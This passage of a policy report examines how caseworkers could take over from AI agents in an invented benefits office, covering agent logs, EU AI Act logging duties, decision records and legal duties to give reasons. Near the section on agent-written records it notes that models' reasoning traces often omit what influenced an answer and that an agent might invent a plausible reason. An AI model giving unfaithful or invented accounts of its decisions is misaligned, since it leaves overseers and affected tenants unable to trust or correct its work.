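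Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented case closer to office work. A firm claims that its agent never emails an attachment to outsiders without a person's approval. To check this, an auditor compares the agent's log with a list of approvals on one server and a list of deliveries on another. One delivered email has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval on the server, which disproves the claim. For another email, the firm has lost the relevant part of the approvals list, so the auditor can't reach a verdict on it.

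The benefits office could similarly compare the agent's log with the bank's list of payments and the mail system's list of letters. Promises are harder to check, because an agreement made by phone or chat has a second record only if the service keeps one. If the agent's log omits Ms Okafor's plan, the bank can show that she pays £30 a month but not what the office promised her in return.

Sokolov addresses a different doubt, whether the provider ran the software it claims. He compares an agent's own record to a logbook kept by the crew, and proposes adding evidence from a security chip in the computer. The chip measures the software as it loads, then signs the measurements, and an outside party compares them with the expected values. Sokolov tested the method on a simulated chip. The check accepted the correct set-up and detected a change to the measurement that represented the model, a reused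 signature and a forged result. With a real chip, a city could confirm which version of the model had decided its claims if the operator had included the model in the measurements, but it couldn't confirm that the agent had recorded every promise.

### Taking over from a recorder

To resume the work, the caseworkers need the current state of every claim. In principle they can work this out from a complete log by applying the events in order. Ms Okafor owed £600 on 2 March and made seven payments of £30 by 10 September, so she owes £390. This works only if the log goes back to the start of the debt, or to a later entry that states the full balance. With only the last 23 days of the log, the caseworkers would know that she had paid £30 but not how much she still owed.

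Software can do such sums for all 900 repayment plans in seconds if the log has a labelled field for the amount, but it can't do the same for the reasons and side agreements. A recorder of tool calls would capture Ms Okafor's later payment date and the reason for it only if the agent had written them in a letter or a case note.

The investigators in Bristol could also fill gaps in the data by asking people what happened. When an agent has handled a claim alone, the caseworkers can ask only the tenant and any official who approved an action.

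Some features that make a recorder trustworthy for an investigation make it harder for a successor to use. Sealing the device and letting only an independent investigator open it keeps the operator from tampering with the contents, but the caseworkers need to read them on Monday morning. A rule that reserved the data for safety investigations would prevent them from doing so. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt the details of every event and give an auditor the keys to only the few under investigation, but a successor needs the keys to all of them. If the provider closes and the keys disappear, the city can prove that the log is unaltered but can't read the details. To prevent this, someone outside the provider would have to hold both a copy of the log and the keys.

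When one pilot takes over from another in flight, she reads the instruments and the flight plan and talks to the outgoing pilot, but she doesn't open the flight recorder. The caseworkers likewise need an up-to-date list of claims, plans and exceptions, and the recorder is more useful as a check on that list. If the agents set up repayment plans through a dedicated tool, a search for successful calls to that tool would find every plan in the log, including any that a summary had left out. If the search finds 912 active plans and the list has 900, the office has 12 tenants to look into before it sends any debt letters.

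## Log-keeping duties in the EU AI Act and proposals for readable logs

A city can choose to run a recorder on its agents, but the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will require high-risk AI systems to keep logs whatever the buyer chooses. Some high-risk systems are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Others do a job listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding for a public authority who qualifies for essential benefits, so the agents in the invented housing-benefit office would be high-risk if the city were in the EU. An agent that ordered the city's office supplies probably would not be high-risk, in which case the Act would not require it to keep a log.

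The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The new date for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) is 2 August 2028, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). The European Commission can also limit some of the duties for certain Annex I products if other EU law protects people equally well, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

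### What the log must record

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the official text, the European Commission's *Article 12*, the log must capture events that help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, that help the provider monitor it after selling it, and that help the deployer monitor it in use.

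All three purposes concern how well the system works. If an agent began paying tenants the wrong amounts, the log would have to help someone notice. But Ms Okafor's repayment plan is an ordinary agreement in which nothing went wrong, so it isn't obviously relevant to any of them.

The article lists minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For a benefits system, the provider has to work out the contents from the three purposes. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define the "traceability" logs are meant to provide. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes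 the translation from law to log fields as "ad hoc", with each designer doing it separately.

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool that checks AI systems for gaps in compliance, gives one idea of the result. It treats six fields as mandatory. In the benefits office, an entry with those fields might look like this:

- AI system: benefits agent 3.1
- time: 2 March, 14:02
- input: document 88213
- output: letter 5507
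- operator: 117
- risk flags: none

A caseworker couldn't tell from the entry alone that there was a repayment plan. If she had access to the city's document store, she could open letter 5507 and perhaps find the plan there.

### Who keeps the logs and who can get them

The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets out the provider's duty, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. If the agents run on the provider's servers and the logs stay there, the city has no duty to keep them and may have none to read on Monday.

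Article 21(2) requires a provider to give competent authorities, the public bodies that supervise the Act, access to the logs it controls if they make a reasoned request. A city benefits office isn't a competent authority, so it can't use this power.

The city has to rely instead on Article 13(3)(f), which requires the provider's instructions for use to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the logs. A city would have its own copy of the logs when the service ended if it had followed these instructions from the first day, but probably not if it first read them on Friday.

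Article 11 also requires the provider to prepare technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex IV, including how the system works, how the provider developed and tested it, and the main design choices. Under Article 18, the provider must keep this documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, and EU countries must arrange for it to remain available if the provider goes bankrupt before then. The articles on logs don't provide for bankruptcy. A description of the product could therefore outlast the logs of what it did for tenants by more than nine years.

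### The standards that will fill in the details

Article 12 leaves so much open that technical standards will largely determine what the logs contain. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards, and the European Commission checks each one against the Act before giving it that legal effect, according to its *General FAQ*.

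Neither of the two logging standards had got that far by the summer of 2026. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development. The standards bodies adopted a related standard on quality management that month, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Comments on the European logging draft closed on 20 August, and the catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18229-1* gives its publication date as 30 May 2027. If that date holds, providers of benefits systems will have about six months to adapt their logs, and the Commission's check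 may take up part of that time.

The drafts are written mainly for engineers and regulators. The introduction to the international standard, which Europe is adopting as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, states that the value of logs depends on whether people can interpret them, and mentions the needs of non-technical staff. But the events that trigger an entry are mostly technical, such as software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks and model drift. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, lists error codes, retry attempts and recovery steps among the required contents. The triggers also include users' requests and their outcomes, which could cover a tenant who asks for a repayment plan and gets one.

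The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must allow "a competent authority or provider" to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A separate clause covers events that help deployers monitor the system, but the definition of traceability doesn't mention deployers or the people who have to continue the work. The draft's definition of an event is more promising because it includes an expected change that does not occur, such as a repayment that fails to arrive on the 10th.

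According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies decided to speed up AI standards by skipping the final vote when the comment stage ends well and leaving the comments for the next version. If they do this with the logging standard, a request that it cover handovers by requiring logs that caseworkers can read could affect the second edition at the earliest.

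### What the caseworkers would have on Monday

Suppose the provider has complied fully, using the fields in the example entry, and the city has its own copy of the log. The table compares that log with the four kinds of operational state.

| Operational state | What the log would probably show | What it could lack |
|---|---|---|
| Case status | Documents received and actions taken, with times | Earlier steps in claims that have been open for more than six months |
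| Commitments in progress | The number of a letter that set up a repayment plan | The terms of the plan |
| Rules in force | The version of the system that was running | The 40 local exceptions |
| Rationale | The official who handled a claim | The reasons and the rejected alternatives |

The log covers case status best, because it lists actions and software can sort them by claim if the entries include a claim number. It covers exceptions poorly, because they are usually stored in the agents' prompts or memory. A new exception for one hostel is unlikely to count as a substantial modification, so nothing in Article 12 clearly requires an entry for it. Article 12 also doesn't require the log to give reasons. The Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but that right adds nothing to the log.

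Keeping logs for only the six-month minimum loses more information, much as a recorder with limited storage overwrites its older data. If the service ends on 2 October, a six-month log starts on 2 April, a month after Ms Okafor agreed her plan, so it includes her later payments but not the agreement.

Logs must be kept for at least six months, and the period must suit the system's intended purpose. The city could argue that a system managing 20-month repayment plans needs at least 20 months of logs. The European draft standard supports longer retention where a system could cause irreversible harm, because logs must then cover the time it takes to identify the harm and find its cause. This might apply to a tenant who loses her home over unpaid benefit, but probably not to a £30 dispute, which is easily put right.

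Other laws may also require the city to keep benefit files for years, and the bank and the mail system have their own records, so the caseworkers would seldom depend on the log alone. They would need it most for arrangements that the agents recorded nowhere else.

### Whether anyone has to be able to read the log

Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't require a log that a person can read. Article 13(3)(f) comes closest, since a deployer can't interpret a log that it can't read. But a provider could satisfy this requirement with a program that turns the log's codes into English. If the program runs on the provider's servers, the caseworkers lose access to it when the account closes.

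The human oversight duty in Article 14 is another possible basis for requiring readable logs. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppose a supervisor wants to check that a manager approved the suspension of a tenant's payments before an agent carried it out. She can't tell if the log shows the two events as unexplained codes with no link between them. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that such a log can satisfy the wording of the recording duty without supporting oversight. The paper treats Article 14 as a stronger basis than Article 12 for demanding records that show what events mean and how they are related.

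*ComplianceAtlas* makes a similar division. Its five checks on logging cover missing events, missing fields, retention, automatic recording and links to the system's version, but not readability. A separate check, listed under human oversight, is whether there is an interface through which the people in charge can understand the system.

Article 14 is weak for a handover because it covers "the period during which they are in use", as *Agentic process evidence* quotes it, and on Monday the agents are no longer in use. If the provider supports oversight with readable records, people can still read them afterwards, but a live dashboard could serve a supervisor just as well and may leave no records.

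Article 26(2) could help the office more than any of the rules on logs. It requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so the city can't lawfully lay off everyone who understands housing benefit. However, it sets no minimum number, so the office might have only two experienced caseworkers for 12,000 claims.

### Proposals for recording how people and agents share the work

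*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual logs are insufficient for work that people and AI systems do together. Such logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. But many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from misunderstandings that nobody repaired. The paper calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum set of things to record. The benefits office could use them as follows:

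- **Authority transitions:** the agent passed Ms Okafor's request to Mr Patel.
- **Declared and observed roles:** the agent's official role was to prepare claims, but it had begun to decide them.
- **Oversight checkpoints:** Mr Patel read her payslip before he agreed to the plan.
- **Repair episodes:** the agent had misread the payslip, and Mr Patel corrected it.
- **Grounding signals:** Ms Okafor confirmed that she understood the payment date.
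- **Final decision ownership:** the decision was Mr Patel's.

A log like this would be far more useful to a successor than the six-field entry, because it would show whom to ask and partly explain the decision. It would still not be a list of active plans, and an exception that applied to every claim from one hostel might never appear in it.

The paper illustrates the schema with an invented hiring process and a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The staff did not recognise what was in effect a promise and refused to pay, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. The examples show what the log would contain, but they don't test whether people would keep it accurately or could use it to resume the work.

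The paper presents the schema as an interpretation of Article 12, a stronger claim than *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* makes. The article's third purpose supports this reading best, because a deployer can hardly monitor a system without noticing when handovers between staff and agents break down. But the article requires logging of events relevant to monitoring, and a provider could reasonably argue that errors and overrides are enough. The schema is more convincing as good practice than as an account of what the law already requires.

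Work that passes through several agents is harder to record. One agent might read a tenant's payslip, a second calculate her benefit and a third write to her. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a set of fields for reconstructing decisions but acknowledges that in such cases no single log contains the whole decision. It suggests a protocol for connecting the agents' logs but leaves the formal specification for later. The Act gives providers little reason to connect the logs, because it treats the whole chain as one AI system, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*.

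Some voluntary standards also require more readable details. One requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is that audit logs record who approved a security-critical action, when, with what settings and with what outcome. This would help a caseworker find out who approved a payment, if the office's provider treated payments as security-critical, but it wouldn't cover ordinary promises to tenants.

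### What developers should retain, and the case against keeping it

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest list of what to keep. Its aim is to help investigators find the causes of incidents in which an agent does harm. It recommends that developers and deployers store complete records of the inputs and outputs of each part of the system, including system prompts, users' requests, reasoning traces and actions, with times and identifiers. It also recommends logging changes to the model and its surrounding software.

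Their recommendations on tools are the most useful for a handover. Developers should record a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, and describe what the agent was probably trying to achieve. In the benefits office, these records would show that Ms Okafor's account had no repayment plan before the agent acted and a £30 plan afterwards, along with the agent's probable purpose. Article 12 doesn't clearly require either record.

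Log retention is a weakness in current practice. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offer to store nothing for some customers. They propose a default period that developers extend if an incident needs investigation, and longer storage for riskier uses, such as helping people with financial decisions. Extending storage after an incident works for investigators, but it wouldn't help a caseworker with Ms Okafor's plan. The plan causes no trouble while the service is running, so nobody would have a reason to keep its record longer until the record had been deleted.

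Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping such records. EU data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, and it overrides the retention periods in Articles 19 and 26 where they conflict. Complete logs may contain passwords and details of health problems and family disputes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can expose workers and members of the public to surveillance by developers and auditors who don't need the information. It recommends limiting what the logs may be used for, controlling access by role, setting retention rules, and extracting only the evidence needed for a particular dispute.

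Software can also remove sensitive details before storing anything, as the logging platform in *Traccia* (2026) does. This works well for studying errors, but a caseworker can't act on "[name removed] will repay [amount removed]". She would need a code in place of the name, and the city would have to keep the list that connects codes to tenants.

The privacy objection is much stronger against full transcripts than against a short record of each commitment. The city needs Ms Okafor's amount, payment date and balance until she has finished paying, and data protection law lets it keep what it needs. It doesn't have the same need to keep every conversation in which she explained her finances. Keeping the short record until the plan ends and deleting the transcript earlier would protect her privacy and give the caseworkers less to read.

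Providers may also object that logs reveal trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that system documentation and software can be sensitive, and suggest letting investigators examine them on the developer's premises or through a restricted interface. Neither arrangement would help caseworkers who need the records every day. But a provider has little claim to secrecy over the city's agreements with its tenants. The case is harder when a system prompt mixes the city's 40 exceptions with the provider's own instructions. If the provider stores the exceptions in a separate file, it can hand them over without revealing its own instructions.

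Setting up a log can take little time. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm that installed Langfuse, an open-source logging program, in about 32 person-hours over two working days. Staff could then trace what the firm's AI had done, which also helped them investigate errors customers reported. But the log identified only the customer organisation, not the individual who had checked a result. Recording individuals would have required redesigning the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with data privacy. The Act requires logs to identify the people who checked a result only for remote biometric identification, but a caseworker looking for the official responsible for a repayment plan would need that information too.

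Reading the log takes much more work than writing it. If the agents make 20,000 tool calls a day, six months of logs contain about 3.7 million entries. At five seconds an entry, reading them would take about 5,000 hours, longer than it would take to get up to speed on all 12,000 claims from good files. Searching by claim number would avoid most of that work, but Article 12 doesn't require entries to include a claim number.

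## Recording the reasons for design and operating choices

Even if a caseworker could search a log by claim number, she wouldn't learn from it why the invented housing-benefit office accepts a manager's letter from residents of St Anne's hostel. She can apply the exception without knowing the reason as long as nothing changes. But if the hostel gets a new owner, or a second hostel asks for the same treatment, she has to know what the exception was for.

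Programmers often face the same problem. In *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011), Michael Nygard writes that a newcomer who finds a puzzling decision can only accept or change it blindly. Either may turn out well, but a team that accepts too many decisions it doesn't understand becomes afraid to change anything, and a team that reverses one may lose a benefit nobody has noticed yet. If the caseworkers can't tell which of the office's 40 exceptions have lapsed, the cautious choice is to keep them all.

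### Two ways to write reasons down

In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the issue-based information system (IBIS), which records a debate as it happens. An issue is a question the group has to settle, a position is a possible answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. For St Anne's, the issue might be what proof of tenancy to accept. One position is to insist on a tenancy agreement, which treats all tenants alike but excludes residents who have none. Another is to accept the manager's letter, which every resident can get but which relies on one person's word.

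Rittel held that planning problems have no definitive formulation. People see the same problem differently, and how they explain it determines the solution they reach. Horner and Atwood's *Design Rationale* describes IBIS as a way to structure the argument through which people who see a problem differently come to a common understanding. IBIS helps a successor by preserving the rejected positions. But the record grows with the discussion, and a caseworker who only wants to know what the office decided has to search all of it.

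Nygard's architecture decision record is much shorter, a one- or two-page text file about a single important decision. Programmers keep it with the code. It has a title and four parts. The context describes the circumstances in neutral language, and the decision sets out the response in full sentences. The status shows whether the decision is proposed, accepted or superseded, and the consequences cover bad effects as well as good ones. When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

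Fowler, in *Architecture Decision Record*, suggests that short records of this kind are worth considering outside software too. One for the benefits office might look like this:

> **Record 12: Manager's letter as proof of tenancy at St Anne's**
>
> **Context:** St Anne's lets rooms by the week and does not issue tenancy agreements, which our standard rule requires. In January we sent back 14 residents' claims for this reason alone.
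>
> **Decision:** We will accept a signed letter from the hostel manager that gives the resident's name, room, weekly rent and arrival date. We rejected rent receipts because new residents have none. We also asked the hostel to issue agreements, but it refused.
>
> **Status:** Ms Reid, benefits manager, accepted this decision on 9 February. There is no earlier record.
>
> **Consequences:** Residents can claim on the day they arrive. We depend on the manager's honesty, so a caseworker will compare ten letters each quarter with the hostel's register. This exception ends if St Anne's starts to issue agreements.

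Nygard's template has no separate section for rejected alternatives or an end condition, so the office has to remember to include them. With this record, a caseworker can answer the question about the second hostel by finding out whether it issues agreements. If St Anne's changes owner, she knows the exception continues unless the new owner issues agreements.

### Whether people write and use such records

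In *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) searched for decision records in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Few projects used them, although the number rose every year. About half of the projects with decision records had only one to five, which suggests that many teams tried the method and didn't stay with it. In the projects that used records more systematically, two or more people wrote them over a longer period.

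de Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, examined 5,800 records from 921 GitHub projects, or about six per project. Around 63 per cent of the records had the status "accepted" or its equivalent from the start, and the researchers object that such records bypass the deliberation they should capture. A successor has less reason to mind, since someone who writes up a decision the next day can still give the reasons. The researchers also compared features of the records with measures of project quality, such as how long teams took to resolve reported problems, and found mostly small correlations. Those measures don't show whether a newcomer understood the project any better.

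Both sets of figures probably make the method look more effective than it is. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), the 921 projects came from a search for files about decisions, so the count excludes teams that never wrote any records.

Most of the evidence that people use the records is testimony. Nygard reports that six to ten developers moved through projects with decision records during the first few months, and that all of them valued the context. *Introducing Architecture Decision Records in Practice*, a 2024 study in which researchers helped an organisation adopt the method, found that teams cooperated better afterwards and that where a team stored its records greatly influenced how useful people thought they were. Runde and Keeling, two IBM engineers, write that their team tried decision records because Runde had spent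 his first two months there searching requirements and chasing colleagues by chat, email and phone to find out what the team could build.

### Why people don't write down their reasons

The usual explanation for why reasons go unrecorded is that one person does the work and another benefits. MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale* points out that designers already know how a product works and why, so writing it down brings them little reward. A benefits manager who has just approved an exception also has other claims waiting, and the person who needs her record may not join the office for three years.

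In 2006, Horner and Atwood asked why far more papers described systems for recording reasons than reported success with them. They found obstacles besides the writer's lack of reward. People doing routine work see nothing worth recording, while people in an unfamiliar situation are concentrating on the problem, and stopping to write can make their solution worse. Some knowledge is tacit, so the people who have it can't put it into words. Writers also can't tell which details a future reader will need, and they seldom find out whether a record helped anyone.

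Parnas and Clements observe in *A Rational Design Process* that people who document a system near the end of a project take its major decisions for granted and write down small details they are afraid of forgetting, so newcomers can't understand the result. In the benefits office, such a writer might record the format of the manager's letter but leave out that St Anne's issues no agreements.

### Naur's case against relying on documents

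Even a complete set of records might not be enough. Naur (1985) argues in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is a theory held by the programmers, and that the program and its documents are secondary. He uses "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do a task and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change the program when the world changes.

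Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it for a different computer. Group B received the annotated program, full documentation, written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored features described at length in the documentation. These additions would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

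Naur's explanation is that changing a program well requires seeing which existing feature a new demand resembles, and people recognise such similarities much as they recognise faces, without being able to state the criteria. A caseworker needs the same skill to decide whether a women's refuge is enough like St Anne's for the exception to apply. Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He calls reviving the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible" and argues that a new team usually does better to discard the program and solve the problem afresh.

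If he is right, the benefits office is worse off than group B, because there may be no group A. The agents applied the exceptions, and perhaps no person ever held the theory of how the exceptions fit together.

His evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Group B did build its compiler, and the account doesn't show how the group would have done without the documents. "Strictly impossible" also follows largely from his definition of a theory as something nobody can write down. Caseworkers can pay most tenants correctly with much less than a theory in his sense. The city also can't adopt his remedy in full. It can write new procedures, but it can't discard 900 repayment plans that tenants are already keeping to.

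### Parnas and Clements on reasons written afterwards

In a 1986 paper, Parnas and Clements in effect reply to Naur, though they don't mention him. They agree that nobody designs software in a rational order, because customers don't know exactly what they want, important facts emerge halfway through, and people make mistakes. They still recommend writing the documents that a perfectly rational designer would have produced, which they call faking the process. Mathematicians similarly publish a polished proof instead of the muddled one they found first, because their readers want to know whether the theorem is true. People who maintain a program likewise want to understand it without retracing how its designers arrived at it.

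Two of their rules would improve the office's decision records. Designers should record every alternative they considered, with their reasons for considering and rejecting it. If information is missing, they should say so where it belongs.

As evidence, Parnas and Clements cite the requirements document for the A-7E aircraft's software. Years after the software entered service, the organisation testing it still used the document to choose tests, and people planning changes used it to establish what could and couldn't change. This is one success, reported by people close to the project, and requirements are easier to write down than the judgement that concerned Naur. But Parnas and Clements claim only that new programmers with good documents don't have to depend "completely" on the old staff, which is compatible with Naur's compiler example.

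### Records written by agents

Lack of time is the usual excuse for not recording reasons, but it is a weaker excuse for agents, which can write a page in seconds. *Context Matters* (2026) studies language models as authors of decision records for this reason. More text can make the reader's job harder, though. If agents wrote a page about each of 12,000 claims, nobody would read them all, whereas a caseworker could read a page on each of the 40 exceptions in an afternoon.

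A record written by a model may also omit what drove the choice, since experiments on reasoning traces show that models often leave out the influence that changed their answer. Parnas and Clements's argument suggests that this matters less for a decision record than for an investigation. A caseworker needs a reason that justifies the St Anne's exception more than she needs its true history, and she can check the reason in record 12 by phoning the hostel to ask whether it issues agreements.

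An invented reason is more dangerous. Suppose the manager told the agent to accept letters from St Anne's but didn't say why. An agent asked to fill in the reason might plausibly write that hostels don't issue agreements. If the real reason was that a flood had destroyed the hostel's paperwork, the exception should have ended when the hostel replaced the paperwork, but the invented reason would keep the exception in force. The office could reduce this risk by requiring each record to name the person who gave the reason, or to state "no reason given", and by having anyone named confirm the text while still in the job.

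The record can also contain a sound reason for a rule that the agent doesn't apply. For example, it might explain the 30-day limit when the agent has learned to accept late payslips. Caseworkers would discover the mismatch only by comparing the record with past decisions.

### How well people understand what agents produce

Software provides the most direct evidence on this, because programmers increasingly take responsibility for code that an agent wrote. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody told the students that they would have to answer questions afterwards.

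The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they knew their own code less well:

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on the first question. The third result is more encouraging for a successor, who often has to predict the effect of a change, but Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions behind it may have been too easy.

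The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own programs with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, and a statistical analysis suggests why: the agent's users started with better code but understood it less, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Well-organised files might likewise partly make up for the city's caseworkers not knowing the claims on Monday. The comparison is limited, though, because the students had directed the agent themselves minutes earlier, on a small program, while the caseworkers would be taking over work they hadn't watched.

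Code comments didn't clearly help the agent's users understand their code. Users whose code had a higher proportion of comments understood it less well. One student said that the comments showed where to add new features but didn't make up for having skipped a full review. The evidence for a link between comments and poorer understanding is weak because the group had only 27 people, and the comments may not have caused the difference. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, which was well behind the best available models by the time the study appeared.

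The wording of agents' code doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) analysed 5,027 Python files from 591 sets of changes proposed by three agents. Over 90 per cent of the constructs were basic, and the mix of levels was broadly similar to that in code written by people. Software graded the constructs, so the study shows that a programmer with basic skills should recognise most of them, but not that she would know why the agent had used them.

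*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested how well AI agents, not people, build on existing code. Across tasks from four benchmarks, the four agents' success rate fell by up to 13.1 per cent when they built on code written by agents instead of people. Many traditional measures of maintainability didn't explain the drop. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were clearer signs. In a benefits office, the counterparts would be which documents count as proof and what happens when one is missing. Many of the 40 exceptions apply at these points.

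The better test for a handover is to give agents' code to people who had no part in writing it. *Echoes of AI* (2025) did this with code that developers had written using earlier AI assistants, and measured how easily a new developer could add features. It justifies this design by arguing that people must remain able to change code by hand, whoever or whatever wrote it.

The students' results are also relevant to who should write the office's decision records. If people understand what they write better than what they approve, a caseworker who accepts an agent's draft of record 12 may learn less about St Anne's than one who phones the hostel and writes it herself. Writing 40 records at half an hour each would take her 20 hours, and the office would then have someone who could explain them.

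## The legal duty to give reasons for decisions

Public officials often have a legal duty to give reasons for their decisions. If the housing-benefit office in this report's example refuses a claim, the tenant will usually have a right to know why, whether a caseworker or an AI agent made the decision. Courts have decided when officials must give reasons, whose reasons count, and how much detail is enough. These rulings suggest what an agent should record about each decision.

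### Reasons given at the time

The leading American case concerned a utility company called Federal. Its managers bought shares in it during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company. The SEC said it was applying principles that judges had developed for people in positions of trust. In *Securities and Exchange Com. vs. Chenery Corp* (1943), the US Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the order. The SEC might have justified the order from its own experience of reorganisations, but the Court held that it could not uphold the order on the basis of findings the SEC had not made. The SEC reconsidered and refused again, this time giving its own policy reasons, and in 1947 the Court ruled in its favour.

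Courts are more lenient with legislatures and with each other than with agencies. They uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and an appeal court may affirm a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons (Stack 2007, *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*). Courts treat agencies differently because Congress gave agencies, not courts, the power to choose a policy. A judge who supplied an agency's missing reason would be making that choice. Stack argues that the *Chenery* rule rests on more than distrust of agencies' lawyers.

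In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without explaining his decision. The government defended it with sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court considered these an inadequate basis for review and sent the case back so that a lower court could examine the documents the Secretary had when he decided. If those did not explain the decision, the court could make the officials involved testify. When a city's AI agent has decided a claim alone, there is no official who can testify about how the decision was made.

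In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency's explanation must connect the facts it found with the choice it made. Regulators had cancelled a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because they doubted that the belts would do much good. The Court found that they had ignored an obvious alternative, since they did not explain why they had not simply required airbags.

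An official can also give a false reason at the right time. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The documents showed that he had wanted the question much earlier and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court concluded the reason appeared contrived and sent the decision back.

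A year later the Court returned to reasons supplied after a decision. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. Nine months later a new Secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo with further reasons. According to the US Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), a department can explain more fully what it thought at the time, or it can take a new decision for new reasons. Nielsen had left the old decision in place, so she could only elaborate on the original reasons, and the reasons in her memo had little to do with them. The Federalist Society reports that Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, because he thought that the memo reasonably explained the decision and that the Court should have considered it. *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking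 Regents* (Eidelson, 2020) defends the majority on this point, though Eidelson had co-written a brief for some of the people challenging the department.

The caseworkers would have the same two options on Monday. If they find a refusal with no reasons, they can decide the claim again and give their own reasons, but they should not invent reasons on the agent's behalf. Deciding again takes time, and the tenant may have to resend her documents.

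### How much explanation is enough

In England, public authorities have no general duty under judge-made law to give reasons for their decisions, but statutes often impose one, and fairness can require it in particular circumstances, as the Law Gazette explains. The usual authority is *ex parte Doody* (1993), which concerned prisoners serving life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary set the minimum time each had to serve after hearing the judges' recommendations. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he had to tell a prisoner what the judges had advised and explain any departure from it. Otherwise the prisoner could not tell whether the decision contained an error he could challenge.

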